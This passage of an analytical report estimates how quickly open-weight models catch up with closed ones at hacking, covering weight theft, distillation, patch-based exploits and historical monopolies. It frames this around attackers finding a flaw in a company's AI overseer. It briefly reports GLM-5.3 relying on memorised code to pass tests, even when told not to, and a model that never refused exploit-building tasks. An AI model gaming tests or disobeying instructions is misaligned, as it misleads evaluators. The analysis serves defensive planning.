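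| One task that both models always solved | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| One task that both models always solved | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |

An attacker could make 71 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one run with Opus 4.5. The extra runs are very useful if V4-Pro gets past a given step one time in 50, but worthless if it can never get past that step. AISI ran the open models on other companies' servers, so its real costs may have differed from the advertised prices.

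### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

AISI warned that its July result couldn't show whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Two more open-weight models came out that summer.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July and has since released its weights, TechInformed reports. The two governments tested it together, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. On ExploitBench, which requires working attacks on 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the leading models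 did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

Kimi K3 was well behind on these averages, but it completed the whole attack on The Last Ones in one of its ten runs. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do that, in April, so the lag between first successes was only about three months.

The best run matters more than the average to an attacker who can fail repeatedly without consequences. If each run independently has a one in ten chance of success, 22 runs give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. If each run cost $46, as with GLM-5.2, the total would be about $1,000, the top of an amateur's budget on RAND's scale. Against a real company, though, the first few failures might set off an alarm, which would make the average more important. One success in ten runs is also weak evidence of the true success rate, which could be below 1 per cent or above 40 per cent.

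Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that the model, like Mythos Preview, can build complete working attacks without human help. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying open models as dangerous. But Nathan Lambert, who is much less worried about open models, agrees about the capability, writing in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 crosses Mythos Preview's threshold "by all measures".

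If they are right, open models repeated the April jump in a little over four months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but gave it only to selected users. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four months and one week later. It planned to hold back the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The lag from Anthropic's announcement to the planned download date is nearly five months.

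Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer estimate, based on a hacking index that the research organisation Epoch AI published in October 2026. GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models on this index but only reaches the level of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August would be January or February, before Mythos Preview.

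The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview at building attacks from known flaws and further behind at other things. Z.ai reported that its model scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*, 2026). CAISI had measured 57.2 per cent for Mythos Preview, though perhaps with a different setup. GLM-5.3 did less well on long operations. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 attacks with many dependent stages, and it completed three of them at least once (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). Irregular had not seen a better result from an open-weight model.

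Ability at one stage of an attack can still be very useful. Browser developers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its research, includes an October test in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Lambert points out that the exploit is only one step in doing harm, because the attacker still has to get people to visit a malicious website.

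### Why estimates for the same model differ

Researchers can disagree about the lag even when they test the same model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses a public index of general ability and finds that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older. The table lists this result beside the government results.

| Measure of GLM-5.2's ability | Closed model it matched | Lag |
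|---|---|---|
| Public index of general ability | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI's combined hacking score | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI's combined general score | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |

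The lag seems to be longer for long operations than for short tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports this pattern in Kimi K3, which did well on short technical tasks. Kimi K3 was also the first open-weight model to complete any of Irregular's long scenarios, which closed models had begun to complete with GPT-5.2, released about seven months earlier. In open-ended research on real software, it made progress but produced no confirmed result. Irregular thinks the remaining gap comes more from unreliability over a long operation than from a lack of security knowledge. For the electricity company, a flaw that an attacker can find through many short, separate trials may therefore be exposed months earlier than one that takes a sustained campaign.

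The measured lag also depends on whether developers can see the test. *How far behind are open models?*, by the team that runs the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, collects about 110 comparisons from 17 tests of various abilities. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The team suspects that developers of open models train on material that resembles the public tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data.

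CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest the same thing. Three leading closed models beat it by 6 to 14 percentage points on a public programming test and by 19 to 38 points on a private one that CAISI wrote. The private test is also harder, which may account for some of the difference.

The WeirdML team also measures lags by score level. For each test, it sets levels, usually five points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model passing each level and the first open model doing so. DeepSeek's R1, for example, passed several levels 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview had. A single open release can pass several levels at once, including some that closed models passed long before. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, passed one level about ten months after a closed model first had, although the model as a whole was less far behind.

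Comparing a new open model with its nearest closed equivalent misses this waiting time, because it measures the lag on the day the open model catches up. If exploiting the overseer's flaw takes slightly more ability than GLM-5.2 has, the company is safe from open models until the next strong open release, even if GLM-5.2 is only four months behind. The WeirdML team's method comes closer to measuring what the company needs to know.

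The estimates also differ on the trend. AISI found that the lag in hacking ability had narrowed since 2025. The WeirdML team found that the general lag was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. Epoch AI's index of general ability gave an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, although a change of one month could easily be noise. Both trends could be real if developers of open models have put extra effort into hacking ability. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a security model and tested it with several Chinese security companies.

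### Matching an old model and catching today's best

All these figures measure how long open models took to reach a level that closed models had already reached. The capability gap to the best closed model is a separate measure, and it can change as soon as a new model is released. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older, had scored 153.5. The best closed model at the time, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.7, about six points above Kimi K2.6. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the gap grew to almost eight points. Anyone with enough hardware could still use Kimi K2.6 to do what closed models had done five months earlier.

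Even the five-month figure is uncertain, because Epoch AI's 95 per cent range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which covers nearly everything from GPT-5, released the previous August, to GPT-5.5 Pro. The ranges for most other models are also skewed upwards, so part of this uncertainty is probably common to all of them and wouldn't affect the comparison.

A safety argument usually depends on when open models will match today's best closed model, and nobody can measure that until they do. In December 2026, for example, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra became the first models to solve Zero Energy, the best defended of AISI's simulated networks. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model should solve it in the first half of 2027. But the lag for this level could be much longer than any on record, because the record only includes levels that open models have already reached.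 It could also be shorter, as it was for Kimi K3's first complete attack on The Last Ones.

### Errors in both directions

Several known errors make the measured lag too short. The most important is that developers of closed models keep their strongest models to themselves for a while before releasing them. Tech Jack Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means* relays a warning from Epoch AI that this makes the gap look smaller than it is. For an attacker who waits for public weights, the full lag is the measured lag plus the time the leader had the finished model before releasing it. If the measured lag is five months and the leader held the model for two, the attacker gets the same ability seven months after the leader did.

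Those two extra months help only a defender who can use the unreleased model, such as the leader searching its own systems for flaws. The electricity company buys its models on the open market, so it starts searching two months later and its head start is still five months. If the leader restricts the release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the company may have even less time.

Memorised answers can also raise a model's test scores. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had partly relied on code memorised in training. It repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when told not to. Memorisation would help less with software the model has never seen. But Irregular has observed the same behaviour in closed models, so memorisation affects the lag less than it affects the scores.

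Other errors make the measured lag too long. A government tester may have only a week to find the settings that work best for an unfamiliar model, while attackers have months, so tests may understate what the model can do. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score was 21 per cent in CAISI's report and 24 per cent in the later joint one, a difference about a third as large as Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

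People who run private tests often use outside companies to host Chinese models so that the developers don't see the questions. The WeirdML team warns that these hosts sometimes run a model slightly badly, which lowers its score without anyone noticing. Closed models may also have an unfair advantage on some private tests. OpenAI has access to most of the problems in one of them, a set of difficult mathematics questions. Evaluators also usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to pass a level early through luck. Open models' true lag on private tests may therefore be less than eight to ten months. But the team expects open models to be even further behind on real work, because large closed developers have more customers to learn from.

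An open model may also be weaker at hacking than its general ability would suggest. Its developer may have deliberately left hacking material out of the training data. The Decoder offers another hypothesis for Kimi K3's poor results, that Moonshot distilled it from Anthropic's models, as a US official alleges. A model trained that way might learn little about anything the original refused to discuss. If an open model is weak for either reason, attackers can train it further on hacking and recover some of the missing ability long before the next release.

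The government tests switch off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. An attacker who signs up for a closed model gets it with those safeguards on, whereas GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten of CAISI's exploit-building tasks. The weaker open model may therefore be more useful to a criminal than the stronger closed one, and its release can add to what criminals are able to do.

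### Which attackers the figures describe

The measured lags apply to anyone who can download an open-weight model and has the hardware to run it. Kimi K3, one of the largest, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each, far more than any home computer has. A criminal group can rent suitable servers or pay a hosting company. A hobbyist who wants to run everything at home has to wait for a smaller model that is equally capable. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year.

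A well-funded state's lag needs a separate estimate because the state may get a model before its release, either by building it or by receiving it from a company in its territory. If the state gains access v months before the public, its lag behind the leader is m + u − v. If m is five months, u is two and v is three, the state is four months behind the leader's unreleased model and two months behind the models the electricity company can buy. Nobody outside these governments and companies knows v, and public tests can't measure it.

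A state can also make better use of the model it has. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation understates the risk, because an attack depends on the model, its tools and the software that directs them. Booz Allen sells cyber security services to governments, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but the argument is sound. Irregular's results suggest that open models mainly lack reliability over long operations, and a hundred specialists could make up for this by stepping in whenever the model gets stuck. Booz Allen also notes reports that suspected Chinese state hackers had used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August 2026.

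## What can end a lead early?

Open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to match the hacking ability of the best closed models. Attackers might catch up sooner by stealing the leader's model, training on its answers, learning how the leader built it or getting more computing power.

### Theft of the weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone who steals a model's weights can run and retrain the model immediately, without doing any research of their own. In *Security*, a talk on protecting AI data centres, Thiergart (2025) adds that the thief can remove the model's safety training.

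If the leader tests a new closed model for two months before release, and open models match it five months after release, a thief who copies it on the first day of testing gets that level of ability seven months early. The thief's advantage shrinks over those months, because the stolen copy doesn't improve while open models catch up. But an attacker with the stolen model might need only a week to find the flaw in the electricity company's overseer.

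*Securing AI Model Weights*, from the security firm Irregular, summarises a study that the firm's chief executive wrote with RAND. The study identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights and defines five security levels, one for each category on RAND's scale of attackers. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 organised criminals and insiders, and level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Even level 5 does not guarantee protection, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn it into detailed requirements, describes it as security that "could plausibly thwart" such operations.

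The most recent public judgement of the leading developers' security comes from a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI and Anthropic are both at or just below level 3, so their defences should stop most criminal groups but not skilled hackers who work for a government.

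Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report. But in its August risk report, Anthropic places state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws outside the scope of its safeguards and says no leading developer is secure against them. Whether a company is slightly above or below level 3 makes little difference to a safety argument that has to hold against state attackers.

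Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were just finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, so they may have improved only slightly since then. Helen Toner, who heads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that the United States was not on track to stop China from stealing its most advanced models.

*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports a former White House official's view that the developers need to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can see. These measures could slow the development of new models. Thiergart was unsure whether a developer could still run a model for customers at security level 5.

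People can also misuse a restricted model without taking its weights. In spring 2026, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models without permission. One was Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic had restricted. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this model was exposed for about two weeks, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, which it could not have done if the weights had been stolen.

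### Distillation

A follower can distil a model using only its answers, without breaking into anything. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that distillation is often legitimate. For example, Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions, and academics routinely distil commercial models for research. Just Security uses the term "adversarial" for distillation campaigns that rely on fraudulent accounts and evade a developer's defences.

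Anthropic made the best-known accusation of this kind in early 2026. According to Fox News, it claimed that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, or fewer than seven a day if spread over 100 days, which is no more than an ordinary customer might send. A single account may look harmless, so a developer has to notice that thousands of accounts are working together.

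Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter limits on China's access to chips, so it has two reasons to emphasise the problem. The US government has since made broader accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the White House accused mostly Chinese actors of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract abilities from American models. China's embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

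In September three US security agencies named six companies, including Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3. MeriTalk reports that the agencies accuse them of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development strategy. This is good evidence that the companies collected answers on a large scale, but it doesn't show how much of their models' ability came from those answers.

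Billions of tokens are too few to replace the first stage of training, in which large language models learn from trillions, but they are more useful in the later stages, where a model learns to work through a problem or use a tool. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that methods applied in these stages can improve a model greatly at little cost.

Distillation doesn't transfer the teacher's weights, its developer's training methods, or knowledge that the teacher refuses to share. Anthropic argues that the student is also unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. This is plausible because the follower chooses which answers to train on and can leave out refusals.

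A follower can't start distilling a model until it has some access to it. If the follower then needs one month to collect the model's answers and two to train and test its own model, it will finish at least three months after the original's release. If the developer tested the original privately for two months before release, its lead is at least five months. Distillation alone is also a poor way to overtake the original model, although a follower can learn from several models and add training of its own.

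In an April 2026 newsletter, *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI examined whether Chinese and open-model companies can compete through distillation and talent. It measured lags of three to four months in general ability, which suggests that these companies can stay close behind the leaders. Open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. This lag might be longer because followers who collect mostly text and code learn less about photographs, but the test is too narrow to show this.

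Developers can block suspicious accounts and share information about them with one another. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, warns that this may not be enough. Direct collection may be fairly easy to stop, but a follower can also buy conversations that other people have had with the model, in which case the developer sees only genuine customers.

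### Methods, staff and proof that something works

A follower who learns the leader's training methods can benefit for longer than one who obtains a finished model, though it must still train its own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Anyone who had stolen that technique before its publication could have used it to improve every model they trained afterwards.

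The catch-up formula can be used to estimate roughly how much such a theft shortens a lead. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is 25 months behind. If it steals methods that represent a year of progress, it needs a third as much compute, and the lag falls to 13 months. This assumes that the follower has the engineers to apply them. Some methods lose their value within weeks because others discover them independently or find something better.

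Methods are harder to protect than weights, which a developer can keep on a few guarded servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways in which methods can leak. The 20 experts they consulted thought that routes involving people were highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. An important idea may take only a few sentences to explain, so an employee can give it away at a party. The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people know all of it, but this also makes it harder for researchers to help one another.

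Developers have begun to take this threat more seriously. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and that Meta keeps its most advanced research group in a building that other staff can't enter. Anthropic has told investors that people have applied for jobs there under false identities and that foreign states might put pressure on its employees. Thiergart mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. Turnstiles and document controls might stop someone else from doing the same, but they don't prevent employees from resigning and taking with them what they remember about how the model works.

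Published papers give everyone the same knowledge at once. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and rival developers built their language models on it.

A leader sometimes helps its followers just by showing that an idea works, because they then know which approach is worth funding. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as an idea that outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer. OpenAI did not publish its training method for o1-preview, yet DeepSeek's R1 matched its scores on several tests within months.

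A more serious case may have begun in December 2026, when the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to the encryption now in use, Faisal reports. The companies have kept their methods secret, but every code-breaking agency now knows that there are discoveries to make. Without the warning, though, organisations would have had less reason to replace their encryption quickly.

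### Security fixes that help attackers

Anyone who studies a security fix can learn where the flaw was and try to attack users who haven't installed the update. This used to take rare skill and a lot of time, which gave users some protection.

That protection is shrinking. In Epoch AI's October 2026 study, GLM-5.3 built attacks from Firefox fixes that had not yet shipped. Each attack cost only about $1,000 and needed one click from the victim.

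Earlier tests suggest how quickly this ability has spread. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to have Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, turn Firefox flaws into attacks. It succeeded in only two cases, and those attacks worked only because the testers had removed some of the browser's normal protections. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, the more capable Mythos Preview built eight working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes and eight from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. These tests used different flaws and conditions, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. But anyone could download a model capable of this kind of work by the autumn, after a restricted model had been able to do it in the spring.

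Software makers can protect users by publishing the code of a fix only when the update is ready, and users can protect themselves by installing updates sooner. The Windows result suggests that hiding the source code isn't enough, because attackers can study the update itself.

The electricity company has a similar problem if its supplier, Norwood, announces which flaw a new overseer corrects. Customers still running the old version are then exposed to a publicly known flaw. The lead may fall to a few days, in which case the two weeks the company needs to deploy the new version would be too long, even if Norwood had finished all the other work.

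### Access to chips

Computing power affects how fast a follower can train new models and how many copies it can run. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues for an American lead of 12 to 24 months, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It attributes the much smaller gap between American and Chinese models to distillation, smuggled chips and rented chips. US prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their main models in data centres in Southeast Asia, which was legal because US export rules covered chip sales but not remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to extend the rules to remote use, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

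Suppose a developer of open-weight models loses its rented chips, and the time between its major releases doubles from six months to a year. If a closed model gains a new ability at a random moment, an attacker who relies on this developer would then wait six months on average for the next release instead of three. The loss would therefore add about three months to the attacker's wait, unless another developer released an equally good model sooner. Attackers could still use any models they had already downloaded.

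A change in policy could also shorten the lead. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter export controls would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If better methods cut the compute needed tenfold a year, the catch-up formula gives a lead of 12 months. If Chinese developers could then rent enough chips abroad to have five times as much compute as they otherwise would, the lead would fall to four months. Renting chips would be much faster than building their own chip factories, so a lead that depends on export rules can shrink soon after the rules change.

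Some observers think that a shortage of chips forces Chinese developers to become more efficient. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 competed with leading American models with about a tenth of the compute. But DeepSeek's reported cost of $5.6 million for V3 covered only the final training run, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Anthropic replies that developers find better methods by running experiments, which also take compute. A shortage probably both pushes developers to be efficient and limits their experiments, so it is hard to predict how many months a chip rule will add to a lead.

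### Sudden and gradual losses

Most of these routes shorten a lead gradually. If distillers get better at avoiding detection, for example, the lag might fall from six months to five, and anyone who regularly compares new models would notice. But a theft can end a lead in a day, even if the lag has held steady for years. Soviet spies and leaked government hacking tools have cut earlier leads short in similar ways.

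Suppose one developer is six months ahead but has a 10 per cent chance each year of a theft that wipes out its lead for that year, so its lead averages 5.4 months. A second developer is only five months ahead because its much better security slows it down, but nobody can steal its model. A safety argument that needs a four-month lead with 95 per cent probability holds for the second developer. It fails for the first, which has only a 90 per cent chance of keeping its lead in a given year, even though its average lead is longer.

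If the chance of theft is p each year, the chance of at least one theft in t years is

1 − (1 − p)^t

The table applies this to the electricity company, which needs four months to replace its overseer and accepts a 5 per cent risk of failure. The calculation assumes that a theft ends the company's lead immediately and that thefts are independent of attackers' ordinary progress.

| Yearly chance of theft | Chance within four months | Chance within three years | Median lead needed without theft, for a total risk of 5% |
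|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | about 10 months |
| 2% | 0.7% | 6% | about 10 months |
| 5% | 1.7% | 14% | about 11 months |
| 10% | 3.5% | 27% | about 13 months |
| 20% | 7.2% | 49% | no lead is long enough |

A small chance of theft barely changes the lead the company needs. But once the yearly chance passes about 14 per cent, theft alone uses up the entire 5 per cent, and a longer lead can't compensate. The company would then have to replace its overseer faster or choose a scheme that still works after a theft.

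The table probably overstates the danger from a state that steals a model for its own use and has no interest in the company. But the danger is greater than the table shows if the company assumes it would know about a theft. A state would have strong reasons to keep a stolen model secret, so public comparisons of models could still show a six-month lag the day after the theft.

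## How long have past technology monopolies lasted?

The record of AI abilities spreading from leaders to followers covers only a few years, but older technologies provide a longer one. In *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, Brow (2017), a US Air Force intelligence officer, compared three military leads from the twentieth century. Brow concluded that Britain's advantage from early-warning radar lasted about nine months, the United States' advantage from the atomic bomb lasted four years, and its advantage from stealth aircraft lasted nearly twenty.

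### Radar, the atomic bomb and stealth aircraft

Britain and Germany both had radar in 1940. The German equipment was better because its shorter wavelengths made it more accurate than Britain's crude Chain Home network. Britain's advantage came from how it used its radar. Air Marshal Hugh Dowding's system sent radar reports to a central command, which sent fighters to meet incoming bombers, so the air force didn't have to keep aircraft in the air around the clock. German units mostly relied on their own radar and had no central command to direct them.

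The Germans detected signals from Chain Home, Britain's radar network, but the general in charge couldn't believe anyone would use such a long wavelength for radar. In July 1940 the German air force's intelligence chief surveyed British air power and left out the radar network. Brow dates the end of Britain's advantage to when Germany adapted its own radar to defend against Allied bombers. Nine months is a generous estimate of how long the advantage lasted, since the Battle of Britain took less than four.

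The atomic monopoly has clearer dates. It lasted just over four years, from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. In 1960 the United States still had almost nine times as many strategic warheads as the Soviet Union, but Brow doesn't count this as an advantage because by then each side could devastate the other.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, expected the monopoly to last at least twenty years. As late as 1948 he wrote that the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the scientists to come close. Others made better forecasts. In September 1945 scientists at Los Alamos, where the project designed the bomb, said publicly that other countries could probably build one "within a few years", because it relied on physics known around the world before the war. President Truman's administration also concluded early on that it couldn't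 keep the monopoly for long.

Groves overestimated the lead by a factor of about five. The electricity company's 80 per cent range for its own lead runs from half its best guess to twice its best guess, which implies an overestimate that large in fewer than one in 500 cases. People tend to remember the worst forecasts, so Groves's mistake alone doesn't prove that the company's range is too narrow. But he knew more about building atomic bombs than almost anyone, and he still misjudged how fast somebody else could build one.

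Spies are part of the reason he was wrong. Soviet scientists learned about plutonium in early 1943, more than two years before the bombing of Nagasaki revealed it to the world, and by January 1945 the Soviet Union had at least two spies at Los Alamos. Brow thinks the Soviets would probably have built a bomb anyway, somewhat later. Even if spying saved them two years, the American monopoly would have lasted only about six years without it. Stalin also gave the project whatever it needed, although the Soviet Union had only about a third of America's share of the world's military and industrial strength, by one index.

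Stealth aircraft are hard for radar to detect because they reflect very little of its signal. The distance at which radar can detect an aircraft depends on the fourth root of its radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects:

detection range ∝ (radar cross-section)^(1/4)

Halving the cross-section therefore reduces the range by only 16 per cent, and reducing the range to a tenth takes a 10,000-fold cut. In the early 1970s most designers thought this wasn't worth attempting. Then engineers at the aircraft maker Lockheed worked out that an aircraft made of flat, angled surfaces could achieve reductions on that scale. They drew on a Soviet physicist's paper that US intelligence had translated in 1971. One of the designers later explained that secrecy hid the details from rivals and also kept them from learning that anyone had solved the problem.

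Brow dates the start of the United States' stealth advantage to the mid-1980s, when it was confident that the Soviet Union had nothing similar. He puts the end at roughly 2002, when a think-tank published its first papers on the defences that China and Russia were building to keep American forces at a distance. The end could also be 1999, when Serbian forces shot down a stealth aircraft that had flown the same route for days, or 2011, when China's own stealth fighter first flew. If the advantage began in 1984, it lasted 15 years to 1999, 18 to 2002 or 27 to 2011.

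Stealth was also tested against a much weaker opponent. The United States designed it to get past Soviet air defences but never used it against them, so Brow calls the advantage over the Soviet Union speculative. In 1991 the United States used stealth against Iraq, which had less than a tenth of American strength on the same index. Stealth aircraft flew 2 per cent of the attack missions and hit nearly 40 per cent of the strategic targets. China and Russia saw this and had countermeasures about a decade later. That decade is a better guide than the full twenty years to how long a lead lasts once capable rivals try to end it.

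### What makes an innovation spread quickly

Brow explains the differences in duration with four variables: the political situation, a country's scientific and industrial resources, its secrecy, and how well it fits the technology into a wider strategy. He considers strategy the most important, followed by an unstable political situation, in which rivals are distracted or too weak to respond. He treats resources as a precondition and thinks secrecy adds only a little time.

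Three cases are too few to rank four variables, and his low ranking of secrecy fits poorly with his own account. German ignorance of how Britain used its radar prolonged one lead, secrecy about stealth prolonged another, and spies shortened the third. His case for strategy is stronger, because Germany had the better radar in 1940 and still lost the advantage.

Brow borrows part of his explanation from the political scientist Michael Horowitz's "adoption-capacity" theory. In this theory, how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much money it takes to adopt and how much an organisation has to change to use it. The spread normally begins when somebody demonstrates that the innovation works.

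The American nuclear weapons project cost $20 billion in 1996 prices, more than most countries could afford. But nuclear weapons required little reorganisation, since a state can run them outside its normal military command, and the Soviet Union caught up quickly once it was willing to pay. By contrast, all the radar equipment that Britain had installed by the end of 1940 cost about as much as one battleship, but it was far less useful without a new command system.

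On Horowitz's theory, a finished attack on an AI system should spread faster than either. A criminal who copies a published jailbreak pays almost nothing and doesn't have to reorganise anything. Discovering the attack may be expensive, especially if it requires a leading AI model, but only the first attacker has to pay for it. The electricity company takes four months to respond partly because it has more to organise, which is the kind of obstacle Horowitz describes.

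### Races between states

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead of its competitors to dominate the world. To judge how large a lead is normal, he listed when ten countries acquired six strategic technologies. The table gives his estimates of the lag between the two superpowers and the year a third country on his list followed.

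| Technology | First country | Lag of the other superpower | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | 49 months | Britain, 1952 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | 36 months | Britain, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | 1 month | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | 4 months | Britain, 1968 |
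| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | 60 months | Britain, 1979 |

Bostrom concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. In three of the six cases the lag was four months or less, and in the other three it was at least three years. In the three short races, both superpowers were already working towards the same goal, so the follower had almost finished when the leader succeeded. The one-month lag in human spaceflight therefore doesn't measure how long a country needs to copy a space programme. China first sent a person into space 42 years after the first human spaceflight.

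Three of the six lags would have been too short if the electricity company had a rival of this kind and needed more than four months to replace its overseer, but all six would have been long enough against a country in the last column. A developer using this history therefore has to decide first whether its most dangerous attacker is already working on the same problem.

The length of a lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Brow puts the Soviet lag on the fusion bomb at nine months, counting from the first American test to the first Soviet one in August 1953. Bostrom's estimate is 36 months. The 1953 Soviet bomb had a different design and only about 4 per cent of the explosive power of the American one, and the Soviet Union didn't test the more powerful type until November 1955. The longer figure is right for comparing the engineering of the two programmes, but the 1953 bomb could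 already have destroyed a city. Someone attacking an overseer likewise needs only a model good enough to find the flaw.

Bostrom also lists much older monopolies. China kept silk production secret for more than two thousand years, under penalty of death, and lost its monopoly after a Japanese expedition captured silkworm eggs and four women who knew the craft. Chinese potters were making porcelain by about the year 600, and Europeans mastered it only in the eighteenth century. Few people then could travel to the source or read about the technique, so these cases are a poor guide to recent monopolies.

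### Commercial products and trade secrets

Business history provides more cases, and economists choose them more systematically. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) measured the time between a product's commercial introduction and the entry of later competitors for 46 major new products in the United States. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

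Agarwal and Gort found that the main cause was easier transfer of knowledge and skills between firms, which reduced the first firm's cost advantage. Growing markets also contributed by giving competitors more reason to enter.

If the decline had been steady, the average would have halved about every 24 years and reached about ten months by 2026. That is not far from the four to seven months that open-weight AI models have recently needed to match closed ones at hacking, but probably by coincidence, because the calculation extrapolates half a century from two averages. The direction of the trend is better evidence than the ten-month figure, since both causes that Agarwal and Gort identify apply to AI. Researchers move between companies and publish many of their methods, and the market is growing very fast.

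A competitor that enters a market may not be as good as the leader, and a firm may stay out for reasons unrelated to knowledge, such as doubt that the product will sell or the need to build a factory first. The economist Edwin Mansfield measured the spread of knowledge more directly, using data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about how a new product or process worked within about a year.

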